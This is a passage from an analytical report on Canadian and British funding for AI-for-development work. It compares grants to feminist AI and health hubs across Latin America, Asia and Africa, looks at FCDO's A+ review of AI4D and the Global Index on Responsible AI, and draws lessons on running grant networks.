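South and Southeast Asia have a separate grant of CAD 500,000, also for 24 months, in IDRC's *Catalyzing Inclusive AI Research Network*. If the other three regions each received the same amount from the main grant, about CAD 847,000 would remain for coordination. This is a rough estimate, and the Middle East hub may also have its own funding, since IDRC does not list that region among the main grant's locations.

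The Asian hub is the Center for Global Digital Justice, which works with IT for Change. Their FemFirst Lab issued a call in 2026 for feminist AI prototypes. IT for Change offers each team 12 months of support and between CAD 10,000 and CAD 35,000, either for a new prototype or for an addition to an existing one. Organisations from anywhere in South Asia and from nine Southeast Asian countries can apply if a woman or a transgender or non-binary person co-leads the team.

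Even the largest FemFirst grant is less than half of what FAIR paid for a prototype in 2021. The Asian hub has also dropped FAIR's requirement that teams begin with a paper, so they can start building sooner but no longer have to research the problem first. Research has a separate call, the FemFirst Research Observatory, which IT for Change's *Call for Proposals* describes as a group of 8 to 12 researchers who will write two papers each.

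### Health hubs in Latin America, Asia and Africa

AI4GH was originally a five-year programme worth CAD 15.5 million, with four regional hubs for sexual, reproductive and maternal health. Unlike FAIR's hubs, AI4GH's hubs choose the teams in their region and pay them through sub-grants, as IDRC's *Regional hubs catalyze AI to improve women’s health* describes. IDRC's *AI solutions improving sexual and reproductive health across the Global South* counts 31 projects in total, but its figures for the four hubs add up to 32.

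The Institute for Clinical Effectiveness and Health Policy in Argentina leads the Latin American hub, known as CLIAS. Its first seven projects were in Argentina, Colombia and Guatemala. In one of them, the University of Buenos Aires is digitising old tissue samples to find out whether AI could help diagnose cervical cancer from national data. The Global Health Network also lists two Latin American chatbots, one for people in remote parts of Colombia who need abortion care and one that teaches Quechua speakers in Peru about sexual health.

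CLIAS also produced papers on the ethics of AI in health care and on how health services in the region already use AI. Cintia Cejas, who leads the hub, told IDRC that Latin America was one of the regions furthest behind in publishing national AI strategies, and that no country there had a fully integrated system for AI in health. Her assessment suggests that the region needed support, and that a lack of need was not why IDRC passed it over.

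The South Asian hub, AI-Sarosh, is a partnership between PHC Global in Pakistan and the GTA Foundation in Nepal. Three of its nine projects deal with mental health, including a model to predict postnatal depression, which affects 37% of new mothers in Pakistan. HASH, the African hub, is based at Makerere University in Uganda and supported ten projects in seven countries. One Nigerian team rebuilt a chatbot about sexually transmitted infections with a large language model so it could give more personal answers and work in Pidgin, Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa.

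According to AI4D, IDRC planned the African network HASH to complement four similar AI4D Africa hubs on gender, climate, agriculture and education. In Latin America, IDRC had regional hubs for feminist AI and for health, but no AI4D hubs for climate, agriculture or education.

### How AI4D money reached the Latin American hub

FCDO joined AI4GH after the first projects had begun. The programme now runs for seven years and is worth CAD 22.3 million, according to IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Global Health*. Part of the added funding came through AI4D, which gave the existing hubs new grants to test their tools in real conditions and bring them to more people.

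The new grant gave CLIAS CAD 535,100 over 36 months. IDRC's *Scaling and sustaining artificial intelligence solutions* describes the grant as part of AI4D and limits it to teams AI4GH had already selected in the region.

The other hubs received larger sums. IDRC's *AI4D-FCDO Innovation* lists CAD 1,155,100 for HASH to expand tools in five countries and develop four new ones through a competition. IDRC's *Scaling responsive and responsible artificial intelligence* lists CAD 644,100 for AI-Sarosh, mainly for field evaluations and work on policy and regulation.

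The table compares these supplements with the hubs' first grants. The Latin American figure in the first column is the amount offered in IDRC's 2022 call, which ICTworks republished, so the actual grant may have differed slightly.

| Hub | First grant (CAD) | First projects | AI4D supplement (CAD) | Supplement per year (CAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HASH, Africa | 1,198,700 | 10 | 1,155,100 | 578,000 |
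| AI-Sarosh, South Asia | 1,198,200 | 9 | 644,100 | 258,000 |
| CLIAS, Latin America | 1,225,000 on offer | 7 | 535,100 | 178,000 |

The three hubs started with roughly equal funding, but AI4D's supplements favoured HASH, which gets more than three times as much per year as CLIAS. CLIAS also received less than AI-Sarosh, but it had fewer projects to support. Per original project, the supplements come to about CAD 76,000 for CLIAS, CAD 72,000 for AI-Sarosh and CAD 116,000 for HASH. Latin America therefore does about as well as South Asia, while Africa has a clear advantage, as one would expect from a programme that began there.

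British money also reaches the region through AI4PEP, AI4GH's network on epidemics. It has supported 15 projects on several continents, including a chatbot in Brazil that helps people identify fake news. IDRC and FCDO have since given CAD 2.15 million for a follow-on project at the Dalla Lana School of Public Health in Canada, but they have not published how much of it is for Latin America.

### IDRC's other Latin American grants

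IDRC has also funded a few AI projects specific to Latin America. The best known is probably Empatía, which studied how AI could help solve public problems. According to IDRC (2022), Mexico's Centro Latam Digital worked on it with Uruguay's Latin American Open Data Initiative (ILDA). IDRC and the Inter-American Bank supported Empatía, which included about half a dozen research projects across the region. The 2022 Paris Peace Forum chose it for a year of non-financial support. IDRC does not give Empatía's budget.

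A smaller IDRC grant of CAD 265,000, *AI4GH pathways to commercialization*, paid for nine months of mentoring and small grants for five to seven health start-ups. IDRC has also supported a pilot call for research that combines AI with geospatial data. The project was meant to involve other research funders in the region, and IDRC's contribution allowed more countries to take part.

Only some of these grants have a published amount. CLIAS's supplement and the start-up project come to CAD 800,100, and the sum offered for the hub's first grant would raise the total to about CAD 2 million. The equivalent total for grants that cover only Asia, including both AI-Sarosh grants, is about CAD 8.3 million. The Latin American figure is too low because it leaves out Empatía, the geospatial call and the region's share of FAIR and its successor. To close the gap, those would have to add more than CAD 6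 million, over three times FAIR's entire budget.

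## What was measured, and which lessons crossed regions

FCDO scored AI4D A+ in April 2025, after the first year of the second phase. On its scale, an A means a programme met expectations, an A+ that it moderately exceeded them and an A++ that it substantially exceeded them. The score covers outputs, such as the papers, datasets and trained researchers that grantees produced during the year. FCDO did not score AI4D's two intended outcomes, better AI policy and wider use of helpful AI tools.

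### How AI4D earned its A+

| Output | Weight | Score | Main results (targets in brackets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy influence | 23% | A++ | 11 policies informed (11), 22 engagements with senior policymakers (22), 27 events (10) |
| Evidence | 23% | A+ | 19 working papers and conference papers (10) |
| Data | 13% | A+ | 6 datasets (3), 513 downloads (400) |
| Labs and skills | 23% | A+ | 28 labs and networks (25), 19 students supported (10), 85 people trained in inclusion (85) |
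| Innovation | 18% | A+ | 57 health innovations (47) |
| Scaling | 0% | None | No target |

Most of these figures are counts of activity. The evidence output, for example, is supposed to cover high-quality research, but its A+ was based entirely on the number of papers. IDRC has a method for rating research quality, called Research Quality Plus, which covers scientific rigour and the context of the research. IDRC had not used it to rate any of the papers, because many came out late in the year.

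The 11 policies are closer to a real effect. Seven of them are probably the African Union's AI strategy and the national strategies of Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and South Africa, all of which grantees helped to draft. FCDO first classed informing a policy as an outcome, then reclassified it as an output. This was reasonable, since a researcher can contribute to a strategy without changing what the government does.

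Networks that IDRC had already built contributed a lot to the 57 health innovations. By IDRC's own figures, the reproductive health hubs had 31 projects and the epidemics network had 15, for a total of 46, one short of AI4D's target. AI4D may therefore have nearly met it with projects that IDRC was already supporting.

AI4D also reached 1,100 people, exactly its target. FCDO attributes the whole figure to first-phase tools, mostly chatbots, from HASH, the African health hub. One of them, BESHTE, gives young Kenyans information about HIV in English, Swahili and the slang Sheng, and had about 500 users.

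Grantees' innovations attracted £950,000 in extra funding, which again equalled the target. FCDO wrote that it had set no targets for outcomes that year and had only established baselines, yet it listed targets for both of these outcome figures. It may have entered the measured values as targets, but outsiders could not check because the results framework was still unpublished.

Some of the scoring is hard to follow. FCDO described the dataset result, which was double the target, as "moderately exceeded", but used "substantially exceeded" for the health innovations, which were 21% above target. It lists 22 labs and innovation networks, not 28, and two of those labs had not opened. FCDO concluded that some targets were too low and recommended more realistic ones.

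The AI4D programme lead and programme manager at FCDO led the review, and their team's portfolio lead checked its quality. All three had a stake in the programme's success. The review's A+ score is good evidence that AI4D made its grants and its grantees were active, but weak evidence that the programme improved policy or people's lives.

### The outside evaluation

IDRC hired the consultancy Genesis Analytics in early 2024 to evaluate AI4D Africa, and used the results to design the second phase. The outside evaluation partly addresses the problem of managers reviewing their own programme, but it covers the first phase, so it cannot confirm the score for 2024–25.

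The evaluation does not appear to be public. FCDO's summary is mostly favourable, crediting IDRC with investing early in African AI, promoting ethical use and taking gender and inclusion seriously. FCDO links one specific change to the evaluators' advice: IDRC redesigned its innovation networks to research AI in their fields as well as support new tools.

IDRC had advertised for an evaluator a year earlier. Its *AI4D Africa Mid-Term Evaluation* (2023) called for an impartial team to examine, among other things, how well the labs, scholarships and networks built skills and whether grantees influenced policy. The results would help Sida and IDRC decide whether to keep funding the programme. Most of the work was planned for March to August 2023, so the Genesis study may be a delayed version of this evaluation or a separate one.

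Genesis Analytics also helped to write a research agenda on AI's effects in Africa, according to AI4D's *Learning Agenda on the socio-economic and political impacts of AI in Africa*. The firm is therefore not a complete outsider to the programme, though there is no sign that this work influenced the evaluation.

FCDO does not appear to have published a 2026 review. In September 2026, Vota gave A+ as the latest published score, which fits the 2025 review. Better evidence may come from IDRC's separate project to evaluate AI uses in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. IDRC hopes this project will guide investment and governance in poorer countries, but Latin America is not among its main regions.

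### What the Global Index can show

FCDO will judge AI4D's policy outcome by how many African and Asian countries improve their score on the Global Index on Responsible AI. The index rates countries on their AI policies, the work of civil society and the wider conditions for responsible AI. It covers five areas: public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion, labour and skills, and safety. A local expert in each country collects the evidence.

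The first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI came out in 2024 and covered 138 countries and jurisdictions, according to IDRC's *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections*. The Global Center on AI Governance released the second edition in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. The second edition compares 135 countries, using evidence from November 2023 to September 2025.

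The table gives each region's highest and fifth-highest scores, out of 100, from the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*.

| Region | Highest | Fifth-highest |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, 63.3 | Costa Rica, 52.3 |
| Asia | Japan, 55.7 | China, 43.6 |
| Africa | Nigeria, 45.9 | Benin, 37.0 |

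Costa Rica scores higher than every African country and every Asian country except Japan. The leading Latin American countries therefore did well without a regional AI4D programme, although their scores are weak evidence of how the rest of the region did. Africa has the lowest regional average, at 22, compared with about 35 worldwide.

The index has three weaknesses as a measure of AI4D's success. The most basic is that scores from the two editions may not be comparable. The Global Center on AI Governance revised its framework for the second edition, which distinguishes more sharply between having a policy and carrying it out. A country could have better rules than in 2024 and still get a lower score. FCDO would need to recalculate the old scores or use a narrower comparison, such as the average number of responsible AI topics that national frameworks cover in the Global South. That average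 rose from 2.5 to 4.7, though most of the growth was in non-binding policy.

Timing is a particular problem in Asia because the Asia AI4D Observatory launched in February 2026, according to LIRNEasia's *AI4D Archives*, five months after the period covered by the new index. Any Asian gains in this edition cannot be due to the Observatory. If the Center keeps to its two-year cycle, a third edition would probably appear in mid-2028, less than a year before the programme ends in March 2029.

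The index also involves a conflict of interest. IDRC and FCDO fund it through AI4D, and the Center that produces it also runs the African Observatory, which tries to improve the policies that the index rates. According to AI4D's *Global Index on Responsible AI*, the East-West Management Institute, which helps lead the Asian Observatory, is another partner in the index. The Center recruited its researchers through an open call and planned to publish all the evidence as open data, so others should be able to check the scores.

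### Latin American results count only in part

The Latin American health hub's two datasets and policy paper were a useful but small part of FCDO's totals. One dataset should help health workers without specialist training find the right images in pregnancy scans. The paper, in Spanish, explains why governments should regulate AI in health care. Without this work, AI4D would still have had four datasets against a target of three and 12 publications for policymakers against a target of nine.

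Better policy in Latin America would not count towards the policy outcome, even though a Latin American development bank helped pay for the new edition of the index.

FCDO has not fully adapted its measures to Asia either. It counts how often people seek out African institutions for their expertise, but has no equivalent measure for Asian ones. Its outcome on scaling innovations still refers to development challenges "in Africa". If FCDO keeps this wording, its reviews may not properly reflect successful work in Asia.

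### What IDRC and FCDO learned in Africa

FCDO's main lesson from Africa was that grantees needed closer links with each other and with the companies and public bodies that might use their work. Alongside the coordination grants for the labs and policy centres, IDRC funded the African Centre for Technology Studies to mentor 13 innovators on responsible AI. The Centre changed its mentoring structure after finding that mentors and innovators needed more direct contact.

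FCDO wanted the expansion beyond Africa to include exchanges between countries at a similar stage of AI readiness. The closest example so far is the network of African and Asian policymakers, which held a private discussion on AI infrastructure, regulation and safety at India's 2026 AI Impact Summit. GIZ and South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council also take part, so the network is not purely an AI4D initiative.

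Latin American groups have joined a different network, the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which the Global Center on AI Governance helped found. Its 15 member organisations include ITS Rio in Brazil and the Latin American group Derechos Digitales. The network gives the Center, an important AI4D grantee, a direct link to Latin America. But the Center does not describe it as an AI4D project, and there is no documented case of either network passing on a lesson from AI4D's African grants.

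Putting inclusion into practice was harder than agreeing on it. From January 2022 to September 2024, four AI4D Africa projects took part in a learning programme on gender and inclusion. Each project team discussed its own assumptions, chose something to change in its work and received help from a mentor. Gilsdorf, Kelleher, Mabyeka and colleagues describe the programme in *What does it take to achieve integration of gender equality and inclusion*.

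Some of the scientists had found earlier gender training irrelevant to their work. One participant compared scientists and gender experts to people on opposite sides of a river without a bridge. Another found the ideas interesting but had trouble building them into models. FCDO later similarly concluded that researchers were most interested in training that was directly relevant to their technical work.

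FCDO recommended applying inclusion principles across all of AI4D's regions, and consultants from Ladysmith and Gender at Work were to help grantees do so until at least 2026. The Latin American health hub already had gender specialists on its team and required applicants to address gender equality. These are good practices, but FCDO does not say the hub learned them from Africa.

The third lesson from Africa was that new money could overwhelm the few institutions able to manage it. IDRC wanted stronger intermediaries and also wanted to help African institutions improve their financial management, but it has not publicly linked this idea to the Asian labs hub. FAIR had already shown that an intermediary's job can be difficult.

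### What FAIR learned about running a network

FAIR's teams included computer scientists, social scientists and activists, who often used different vocabularies. The A+ Alliance found workshops essential for giving new and prospective grantees a shared understanding of feminist AI. Regular meetings then helped teams keep to a tight schedule and drop less useful lines of research. The alliance also considered community involvement indispensable, although it wanted more research on how to do it well.

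AI4D Africa's learning programme took a similar approach, and one of the organisations supporting it was Women at the Table, which co-led FAIR. FAIR's experience could easily have reached Africa this way, but FAIR had few finished lessons to share when the African programme began, only months after FAIR's first call for proposals. The alliance later recommended adapting its human rights toolbox to Africa, which suggests that much of this work remained to be done.

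FAIR also learned that standard grants did not suit every project. In its fourth round, it tied funding to each team's work plan and budget because some teams needed more money than others. IT for Change also varies the size of its prototype grants in Asia, but does not say it took the idea from FAIR.

The most practical lessons came from the Costa Rica Institute of Technology, which managed FAIR's money. IDRC required a budget in Costa Rican colones but sent Canadian dollars, and the institute made most of its payments in US dollars. Estrada and colleagues, who worked on the project there, describe what happened next:

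- In the first year, the institute used one fixed exchange rate to keep its accounts simple. It then had to redo its financial reports several times to satisfy IDRC.
- For the second year, a new IDRC grant manager wanted the rate from the day of each advance.
- For the final report, IDRC wanted the rate from the day of each transaction. The institute had to adjust three years of payments.

These problems affected the whole network, because IDRC sent each year's money only after approving the previous year's financial report. Approval normally took about three months, but the second year's took far longer. The institute's project team also changed after two years, and the university's leadership changed three times in a similar period.

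Contracts caused further delays. Costa Rican law required them to be in Spanish, so the institute supplied English copies to help teams understand what they were signing. Some partner institutions wanted contracts in their own languages, which the institute could not provide. In the last year, late signatures were especially damaging because IDRC would not extend the final deadline.

IDRC held back the last 15% of the budget until it had approved the final report. On a grant of CAD 2 million, that would be about CAD 300,000. The institute had not planned for this and covered the gap with a loan. Estrada and colleagues recommend a reserve of at least 10%, but a 10% reserve would have covered only two-thirds of the amount withheld.

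They also recommend using a single currency where possible and involving an auditor from the start. FAIR got its auditor only near the end, who then helped greatly with the final accounts. This is the fund manager's own account, but it is credible because the institute also blames its improvised accounting and poor preparation for staff changes.

IDRC has not publicly shown that it changed its rules on currencies or final payments as a result. Those rules matter for the Asian labs hub because it will also pass money to several institutions. If IDRC held back 15% of that grant, the hub would have to cover about CAD 440,000 until the final accounts were approved.

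### The Asian budget and Canada's security rules

The only documented transfer between regions is the structure of the Asian budget, in which each funder pays for whole budget lines. FCDO describes this structure as a benefit of the second phase's first year, when most of the work was in Africa and IDRC had to adapt to FCDO's financial and reporting requirements.

This should save time, but the lesson is about administration, not how to build a good lab or influence a government. The arrangement may also make some Asian work more vulnerable to British aid cuts, because if FCDO withdrew from a budget line, IDRC would have to replace the whole amount or drop the activity.

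Canada's research-security rules ban funding for researchers with ties to certain organisations. FCDO reported that this could limit IDRC's grants to some institutions in the Indo-Pacific, and rated the risk to the programme's delivery as moderate.

IDRC was using publication records to estimate how many researchers had such ties. It planned to adjust the programme once it had the results, but does not appear to have published them. The rules could affect the choice of partners as well as individual grants, because a hub that makes sub-grants with IDRC's money would probably also have to check its researchers' affiliations.
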